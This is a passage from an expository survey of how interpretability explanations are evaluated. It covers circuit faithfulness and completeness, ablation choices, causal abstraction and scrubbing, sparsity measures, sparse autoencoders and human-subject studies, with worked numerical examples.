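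But when the team ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, including some that did little of it before. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and adopted a stricter completeness test than the formula above. Under this test, for every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave similar logit differences. The circuit did well when they chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time. But when they searched for the worst K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

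They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, so it would score better than the 26-head circuit on faithfulness alone. But removing heads at random showed that it was much less complete.

The minimality test was easier to pass because its threshold was low. Every head in the circuit had some set K for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

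Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. This result supports their account without ablation, though they admit that someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit. The account covers only attention heads. The team left the MLPs intact when testing the circuit, and the model failed when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

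### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit can also consist of much smaller parts. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should follow "The parents" with "are", not "is". They ranked individual MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the top ones and set the rest to their mean activations. A circuit of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences.

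Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. Many researchers had assumed that neurons were too entangled for this and that sparse autoencoders were necessary. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking method reduced them further. Circuits made of neurons also avoid the unexplained error that sparse autoencoders leave because they reproduce the model's activity only approximately.

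The circuits were not easy to read even when they scored highly. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

They then tested what particular neurons do. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, and scaled each group's activity up or down. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but scaling the "state" group did not. Such experiments test whether a part has the role its label describes, which faithfulness and completeness do not measure.

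### How the details change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same one. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with different settings. The original score was 87%, but some settings gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

One choice was whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating connections gave substantially higher scores. The version that also used the token positions specified by the circuit matched the original claim most closely, but its median score was well over 100%. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues ablated every token position or used resampling instead of means. Scores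 rose with the number of sentences used to compute the means, and were higher when "John" came before "Mary" in the opening clause.

The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands.

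Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a researcher who claims that particular connections matter should ablate connections. The type of ablation is harder to choose, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input of a given length. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information unchanged, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

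Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model because they used resampling, while the answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation. With a key based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. For the indirect-object sentences, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should cover only how the model chooses between the names.

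### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Automatic methods use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so a researcher also needs to know whether the circuit with the higher score is the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of circuits of exactly the same size, so neither could score higher just because it contained more of the model.

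They gave each circuit two scores:

- **F**, faithfulness, is how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 validation prompts. The main version is the negative of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
- **Q**, behaviour, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 different prompts, including the model's mistakes. For one task, Greater-Than, it is how often the circuit completes a range of years with a later year.

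Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other W. Faithfulness misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

For example, if B agrees with the model on 95% of test prompts and W on 90%, but W has the higher faithfulness, the pair counts as a misranking.

Geng and colleagues used circuits from four automatic discovery methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on four tasks in pretrained language models. The last column shows how much lower Q was, on average, for the circuit that faithfulness wrongly ranked higher under resampling.

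| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss in Q under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

Under resampling, the misranking rate ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%. Two other versions of faithfulness, based on logits and probabilities, had similar rates overall. However, the losses were small. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point difference is only three runs out of 300. Some of the misrankings under resampling may be due to chance.

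The losses were larger when the team made its own circuits by swapping parts of a published circuit for parts outside it. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of these circuit pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, slightly worse than chance. The circuits it wrongly preferred under zero ablation had a Q about 26 points lower on average. But in comparisons between the published indirect-object circuit and altered versions of it, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation.

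Measuring Q also requires an intervention. Geng and colleagues get a circuit's answers by resampling, which replaces everything outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. The rates in the resampling column therefore compare two scores from the same kind of ablation, while the rates for mean and zero ablation also include any disagreement between that ablation and resampling. If Q had used zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method. Resampling is a reasonable choice because the published indirect-object circuit reached a Q of 99%, and circuits generally did worse as the team replaced more of their parts. But Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the real mechanism.

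They suspected that misrankings occur because ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs whose Q differed by at least half a point and restored the full model's own signals at some of the ablated connections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness, on both the validation prompts and the held-out ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough.

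This is good evidence that the replacement values contribute to misranking. However, the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and needed only one to succeed, so the figure of 96 doesn't mean a typical restoration fixes the ranking. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it would not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better way to score circuits.

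### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A circuit can be perfectly faithful while the researcher's account of what it computes is wrong. Interchange interventions test that account. The researcher writes down an algorithm, specifies where the network stores each of its intermediate values, and predicts the network's output when one of those values is replaced with the value from another input.

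Imagine a network that computes (a + b) × c. A researcher hypothesizes that it first computes a + b and stores the sum in a certain group of neurons. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 9. On (4, 1, 2), the sum is 5 and the output is 10. The researcher reruns the first input, but replaces the activity of those neurons with their activity from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 5 × 3 = 15. If the network stores the sum somewhere else, it may still output 9.

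The swap has to produce a specific new answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether the behaviour survives. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the formal definition. A causal model has an equation for each variable, and an intervention overrides the equations for the chosen variables and leaves the rest unchanged. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires agreement for all pairs of inputs, and uses the idea to train networks with a chosen structure. Researchers usually cannot try every pair, so they test a random sample. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses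 the accuracy to measure how good an approximate abstraction is, and places activation patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing in the same framework.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every ordinary input correctly but fails the test. The failure is evidence only against the proposed locations, because the network might store the same values elsewhere or spread them over many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search therefore uses gradient descent to look for combinations of neurons that pass.

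Passing the test is less informative when the search for a mapping between network and algorithm is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that the mapping may be highly entangled and give little intuition about the network's behaviour. A sufficiently complicated mapping could do part of the computation that the researcher credits to the network. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would be a natural check.

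### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues proposed another strict test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher hypothesizes which parts of the model matter and which property of the input each one's output depends on. The test then replaces each of those outputs with the same part's output on a random input that shares the property. For all other parts, the replacement can come from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do about as well as before.

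Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment with similar logic. They believed that certain heads in the indirect-object circuit mainly encode where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it was. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position had very little effect. Changing the position reduced the logit difference by nearly the same amount as patching the heads that read this information.

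Full causal scrubbing is more demanding because it treats every path through the model separately. If a head sends its output to five later parts, each can receive a replacement from a different input. According to Miller and colleagues, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, and a path can go through or around each of them. That gives 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, even when all the heads in a layer are counted together.

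A vague hypothesis can also pass too easily. If a researcher states that every part of the model depends on the entire input, the test allows only replacements from an identical input, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

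Many circuits in this network reproduced XOR without error, and each allowed several interpretations of what its neurons computed. Two different algorithms also reached perfect accuracy under interchange interventions, each in several places in the network. These tests can rule out a wrong explanation, but they could not identify a single correct one for this network.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. The explanations covered the same behaviour at the same level of detail but described different internal steps. They therefore differ from the multiple explanations scientists often accept, which answer different questions or simplify the same thing in different ways. Researchers could accept any explanation that helps people predict or control the model, or they could add stricter criteria. Two-input XOR also makes rival explanations unusually easy to find, because its four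 possible inputs provide few opportunities to tell them apart.

Larger models show a related problem. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. The researchers ran ACDC separately on common tokens, rare tokens and several groups in between, three times each, and got 75 circuits.

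ACDC found different circuits for common and rare tokens, which would usually suggest different mechanisms. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same group also gave different circuits that worked equally well. The researchers think ACDC chooses more or less arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. As a control, they trained small models to use two different rules, and the same analysis detected the difference.

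Bayat Makou and colleagues could see this only when they tested the exact connections in each circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection from any part in the circuit, including connections that are not in the circuit. On the copying task, these extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The way researchers compare circuits can also make them appear similar. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with a weight-sparse one, in which training had fixed 75% of the weights at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads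 out of ten.

Many heads had equal scores, though, and the software broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. Comparing groups of connections gave 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

Some of their other findings held up better. When they extracted circuits in different ways, the differently trained models stayed in the same order by circuit size. Sheng and Fu also removed parts that appeared in the circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the single rules. In the weight-sparse model, this lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%.

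## Counts of size and sparsity

A circuit can be faithful but too large for anyone to follow, as Arora and colleagues found with their circuits of neurons. Researchers therefore also measure the size of explanations, assuming that fewer parts are easier to understand. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) say that a decision tree with five nodes is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000, but that it is less clear whether a designer should reduce the number of nodes or the average path length.

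### What researchers count

| Explanation | Usual count |
|---|---|
| Linear model | Non-zero coefficients |
| Set or list of rules | Number of rules, or total number of conditions in them |
| Decision tree | Nodes, or depth |
| Attribution | Entropy or Gini index of its values |
| Circuit | Parts (nodes) or connections (edges) |
| Sparse autoencoder | L0, the average number of latents active at once |

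Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, measure a model's size by adding up the lengths of its rules. The rule "if age is over 60 and blood pressure is high, predict high risk" has two conditions, so its length is 2. A model with rules of length 1, 2 and 3 has a size of 6. To give each model a score between 0 and 1, they divide the size of the smallest model in the comparison by that model's size. If the smallest model has a size of 6, it scores 1 and a model of size 12 scores 0.5. Adding a third model of size 3 would cut these scores to 0.5 and 0.25, although neither model has changed. Margot and Luta concede that their count may seem naive, and they combine it with measures of accuracy and stability.

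The count also depends on how the researcher writes the model. A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions on every path has seven question nodes and eight end points. The same tree written as rules has eight rules with three conditions each, or 24 conditions in total.

Comparing different types of model is harder still. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They use sparsity in linear models and tree size as stand-ins for interpretability, but say that these don't allow a consistent and objective comparison across model types. One of the methods they tested, k-nearest neighbours, predicts from the most similar stored examples, so it has no coefficients or nodes to count. They also found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

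### Entropy and the Gini index

Most attribution methods give every input feature at least a small value, so counting the non-zero values says little. BEExAI's *Metrics*, the documentation for a software package that scores explanations, describes two measures of how concentrated the values are. Both start from each feature's share of the total:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

where aᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Entropy, which the package calls complexity, is

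entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and lower values mean a more concentrated attribution. For the Gini index, which the package calls sparseness, the researcher sorts the n shares from smallest to largest and computes

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ pₖ (n − k + 0.5)/n

A higher Gini index means a more concentrated attribution. For the shares (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the sorted shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and their multipliers are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The products of shares and multipliers sum to 0.275, so the Gini index is 1 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.45. The entropy is 0.25 from the large share plus 0.23 from each small one, or 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

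| Shares | Entropy (lower is sparser) | Gini (higher is sparser) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The last two rows show that the measures can disagree. The attribution that leaves out two features completely is sparser by entropy, while the one with a single dominant feature is sparser by the Gini index.

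Gini scores also depend on the number of features. The highest possible Gini index is 0.75 with four features and 0.99 with a hundred, so neither case can reach the 1 that the BEExAI documentation gives as ideal. Researchers should therefore compare Gini scores only between attributions with the same number of features.

Neither formula takes the model as an input. Even if a model uses only the second of four features, each formula gives the same score to the shares (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). A method that always gave all the credit to the top-left pixel would get the best possible score on every image. A faithful attribution for a model that uses all its features equally gets the worst score.

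### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

Lage and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They wrote sets of rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system had used the rules to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or judged whether changing one fact would change the recommendation.

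The team ran three experiments in each of the two settings. One varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5). Another varied the number of recurring concepts (1, 3 or 5), each a combination of conditions such as "calm, or nodding and sunny". Participants saw the concepts either spelled out wherever they occurred or defined once on a separate line and then used by name. The third experiment varied how often each condition appeared.

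Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but analysed only 367 after excluding those who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes on a question. The table gives the estimated extra time for a correct answer.

| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more recurring concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
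| Defining concepts separately | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

The two effects involving concepts were statistically significant in both settings, the effects of length in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither. An extra concept took a reader about as much time as five or six extra lines, so counting all parts equally leaves out the most important difference.

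A rule set with a lower size count can take people longer to use. Suppose a combination of three conditions appears twice in a set of rules, adding six conditions to its total length. Defining the combination once and using its name twice reduces this to five, but participants in a study by Lage and colleagues took longer when combinations had names. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, in which case better highlighting might remove the effect.

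None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The team had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so they probably spent longer on difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. Difficulty ratings largely followed response times, although Mechanical Turk workers may dislike slow tasks because finishing sooner earns them more per hour.

Prior knowledge may affect whether people find smaller models easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which people found larger models more comprehensible on one dataset and smaller models more comprehensible on another. The paper suggests that most studies favouring small models test whether people can follow the rules, whereas this experiment also drew on what people already knew about the subject. An extra condition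 may make a rule easier to accept if it matches something the reader already believes.

The format of the rules also matters. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people performed better with decision tables than with trees or lists.

In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), participants compared two equally good solutions to a packing problem and consistently favoured the less complex one. This shows a preference for simplicity, but not how much accuracy or detail people would give up for it.

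### Small models with visible workings

People who can follow an explanation do not necessarily make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model.

In the first experiment, the model used either two features of an apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Participants saw either the full formula or only the model's predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, with all eight features listed, so only the presentation of the model differed. For each test apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

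People who saw the two-feature model's formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Following them would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than those who could not.

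| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did people who saw the formula correct mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the apartment with three bathrooms |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Yes, for the same apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

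Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. People who understood the formula may instead have guessed that the prediction would be high and then stayed close to their guess. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still did worse when they weren't warned. This makes overload the more likely explanation, though guessing may have contributed in the first two experiments.

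The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught mistakes, but it did affect how well they predicted the model's output. In the first two experiments, the visible eight-feature formula led to the worst predictions of the four presentations. A small count is therefore reasonable evidence that people can predict what a model will do if they can see how it works, but much weaker evidence that they will use the model well. These experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the participants were not experts.

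### Sparsity and reconstruction in sparse autoencoders

For a sparse autoencoder, the number of parts affects accuracy as well as readability. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give the formula for a common type:

x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

x is the list of numbers from one layer of the model. W_enc turns it into a strength for every latent, TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and W_dec adds up the corresponding patterns to give the reconstruction x̂. The b terms are learned constants. In this design, L0 is K.

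Suppose x consists of three unrelated patterns of equal length with strengths 5, 3 and 1. The total squared size is 25 + 9 + 1 = 35. Keeping only the strongest pattern leaves a squared error of 10, or 29% of the total. Keeping the strongest two leaves 1, or 3%. A lower L0 gives the reader less to interpret but leaves more of the model's activity unexplained. Researchers compare autoencoders at the same L0 or the same reconstruction error because it is easy to improve either number at the expense of the other.

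### Splitting, absorption and the wrong L0

Pressure for sparsity can also change what the latents represent. In **splitting**, several narrow latents replace a broad one. For example, an autoencoder might represent a comma with two latents, one for punctuation and one for commas. A single comma latent can represent both facts, and the same is true for full stops and question marks. Fewer latents are then active at once, but a researcher has more of them to label and may find none for punctuation in general. The narrow latents may still describe the model's activity accurately, in finer detail.

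**Absorption** is harder to notice. A model might represent "starts with S" with pattern s, and add a second pattern h for the word "short". A straightforward autoencoder would use two latents on "short" and one on other words beginning with S. If a tenth of these words are "short", it uses an average of 1.1 latents per word. Training can reduce this to 1.0 by changing the second latent's pattern to s + h, so that this latent reconstructs "short" by itself. The reconstruction is equally good and sparser, but the "starts with S" latent now fails to activate on "short". A researcher who looks only at that latent's strongest examples will probably label it "starts with S" and miss the exception.

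A wrongly chosen L0 can make an autoencoder mix separate patterns in one latent. Suppose two perpendicular patterns a and b, each of length 1, occur together 80% of the time and alone 10% of the time each. An autoencoder with one latent for each pattern makes no error if it may use both at once. If it may use only one, it misses a pattern whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.8. Replacing the b latent with an equal mixture of a and b reduces the error to 0.05, because the mixture reconstructs the two patterns without error when they occur together. Training would therefore favour the mixture, even though it is not one of the model's patterns.

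Setting L0 too high causes a different problem. If the autoencoder can always use two latents, the patterns a − 0.2b and b − 0.2a can also reconstruct every input without error, so they get the same reconstruction score as the correct patterns, a and b. The best L0 is therefore the one that matches the number of patterns the model uses, not the lowest one, though researchers usually do not know that number.

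An autoencoder with the correct L0 can still learn the wrong latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a layer in which exactly 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at a time, and gave it an L0 of 8 and 8,192 latents. The pattern each neuron adds to the layer's output had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest latent, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

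### Training a sparse model

Another approach is to train the model itself to have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models this way on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also allowed only about one in four units to be active at each point where they measured activity.

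One study compared sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen level of performance when everything outside the circuit was set to its mean activity. Circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted its training data equally well.

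Part of this difference probably comes from how the team counted. The team's search removes whole parts rather than individual connections, and the team then counts every non-zero weight between the parts that remain. If 50 parts each feed 50 others in an ordinary model, there are 2,500 connections. If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, and the zeros are spread at random, the same parts would have two or three. The smaller count means a reader has fewer connections to trace, but it does not by itself show that the sparse model uses a simpler algorithm.

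The team also read three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. It chose circuits for tasks that looked simple. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model use one bracket where it needed two. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size. The circuit's diagram shows only seven parts and four connections, partly because the team removed some redundant parts by hand and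 adjusted others to compensate.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero shrank the circuits but worsened the model's predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

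Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and another of their measurements illustrates this by favouring different models. They replaced each part's activity with one of two values, on or off, and checked whether the circuit still worked. If a circuit still works, a reader needs to explain only when each part is active, not how strongly. Keeping more non-zero weights generally improved results on this test, although the results were noisy, while keeping fewer produced smaller circuits.

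The researchers also admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Values with the same claimed meaning were interchangeable on some tasks, but not consistently. The researchers replaced the values of the supposedly irrelevant parts with means instead of values from random inputs. Early experiments had shown that using values from random inputs was a much harder test. They argue that means are more likely to make a circuit look worse than better, and they checked that removing the circuits severely damaged performance.

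Korznikov and colleagues made the activity sparse instead of the weights. Their small model, trained on children's stories, uses exactly 8 of 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer at a time. Its neurons had an average automated interpretability score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 0.5 for guessing. Limiting activity worsened predictions, but they estimate that making the layers about 2.3 times wider would make up for cutting active neurons from 64 to 8.

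They then looked for circuits on 15 further prompts. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to retain 95% of the probability the model gave to its chosen next word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, while Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work across a whole task, so the sizes are not comparable.

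## Judgements by people and domain experts

Counting parts relies on an assumption about what people find easy to understand. Researchers can also test people directly, using three kinds of task.

Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans and gives a short explanation for each decision. Researchers could ask participants to rate how clear or convincing the explanations are, or to use them to predict what the model will decide about new applicants. They could also have loan officers work with the explanations for a few months and check whether the officers make better loans.

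| Task | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating an explanation | Measures it directly | Can't show it, because participants don't see what the model computes | Shows only whether people expect it to be useful |
| Predicting the model's behaviour | Doesn't measure it | Gives partial evidence | Shows it for jobs that depend on prediction |
| Using it in real work | Doesn't measure it | Can't show it, because an unfaithful explanation may still help | Shows it for that job and those users |

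Prediction gives only partial evidence of faithfulness because an explanation can match the model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Suppose the bank's model rejects people by postcode, and nearly everyone in the rejected postcodes has a low income. The explanation "rejects low incomes" would let people predict almost every decision, although the model never uses income. A researcher would have to test high-income applicants from those postcodes to find the error.

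People who can predict a model's answers don't necessarily use it well. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that prediction tests are poor guides to success in real tasks. For example, a loan officer may need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and being able to predict its answer doesn't tell them this.

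### Finding the word that doesn't belong

An early alternative to asking for ratings came from topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. A topic is a list of words with probabilities, and researchers usually look at the most probable ones to decide what it is about. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether people could see a theme in these lists. Lecture slides by Mayhew (2013) give the steps of their word-intrusion test:

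1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask a participant to find the intruder.

Given the words "goal, league, coach, butter, match, team", almost everyone will choose "butter" as the intruder. If the topic has no clear theme, participants have to guess and will be right about one time in six. The score is the share of participants who find the intruder. Participants aren't asked whether the topic is "meaningful", so they can't raise the score by being generous.

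Chang et al. ran the test on Amazon Mechanical Turk with three kinds of topic model. Until then, researchers had mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to documents it was not trained on. Chang et al. found that models with better held-out likelihood could have less meaningful topics. A model can improve its predictions by grouping words that occur together but that no reader would recognise as a theme.

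These topic models are old, but the result still matters for anyone who assumes that a more accurate model will be easier to read. The test measures a topic's coherence, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The word lists come directly from the model, so what they show of it is accurate, whether or not anyone can find a theme in them.

### Predicting a model's output

Prediction tests are easy to design badly. If a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly, a reader who labels every review correctly will predict the classifier's output 90% of the time without any explanation. An explanation can improve that reader's predictions only on the reviews the classifier gets wrong. An explanation can also reveal the classifier's output. A participant who reads "the reviewer hated the ending" can guess that the classifier predicted "negative" without understanding the classifier.

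Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to separate the effect of explanations from confounding factors. Participants predicted a model's output on new inputs, or on altered versions of an input they had already seen. The second kind is a counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation for classifiers of text and tables:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input;
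- Anchor, which gives a rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same;
- Decision Boundary, which shows changes to the input that would change the prediction;
- Prototype, which compares the input with typical examples;
- Composite, which combines the other four.

They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict classifiers of tabular data, and Prototype helped in the counterfactual tests. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which explanations helped. This is direct evidence against substituting ratings for a prediction test, although it comes from the models and explanation methods of 2020.

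*InterroLang* (2023) used both predictions and ratings to evaluate a system that answers questions about a text classifier. Each participant received nine inputs and a random sequence of explanations for each. After every explanation, they could guess the classifier's output or ask for the next explanation. They then marked each explanation as helpful, unhelpful or unused. The helpfulness ratio is the number of "helpful" marks divided by the total number of "helpful" and "unhelpful" marks, so 12 helpful and 4 unhelpful marks give 12/16, or 0.75. Simulation accuracy, the share of correct guesses, is a useful check on this ratio because people can find an explanation helpful and still guess wrong. But only six people took part, and four of them were authors of the paper, who knew the system far better than an ordinary user would.

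### Predicting when a unit is active

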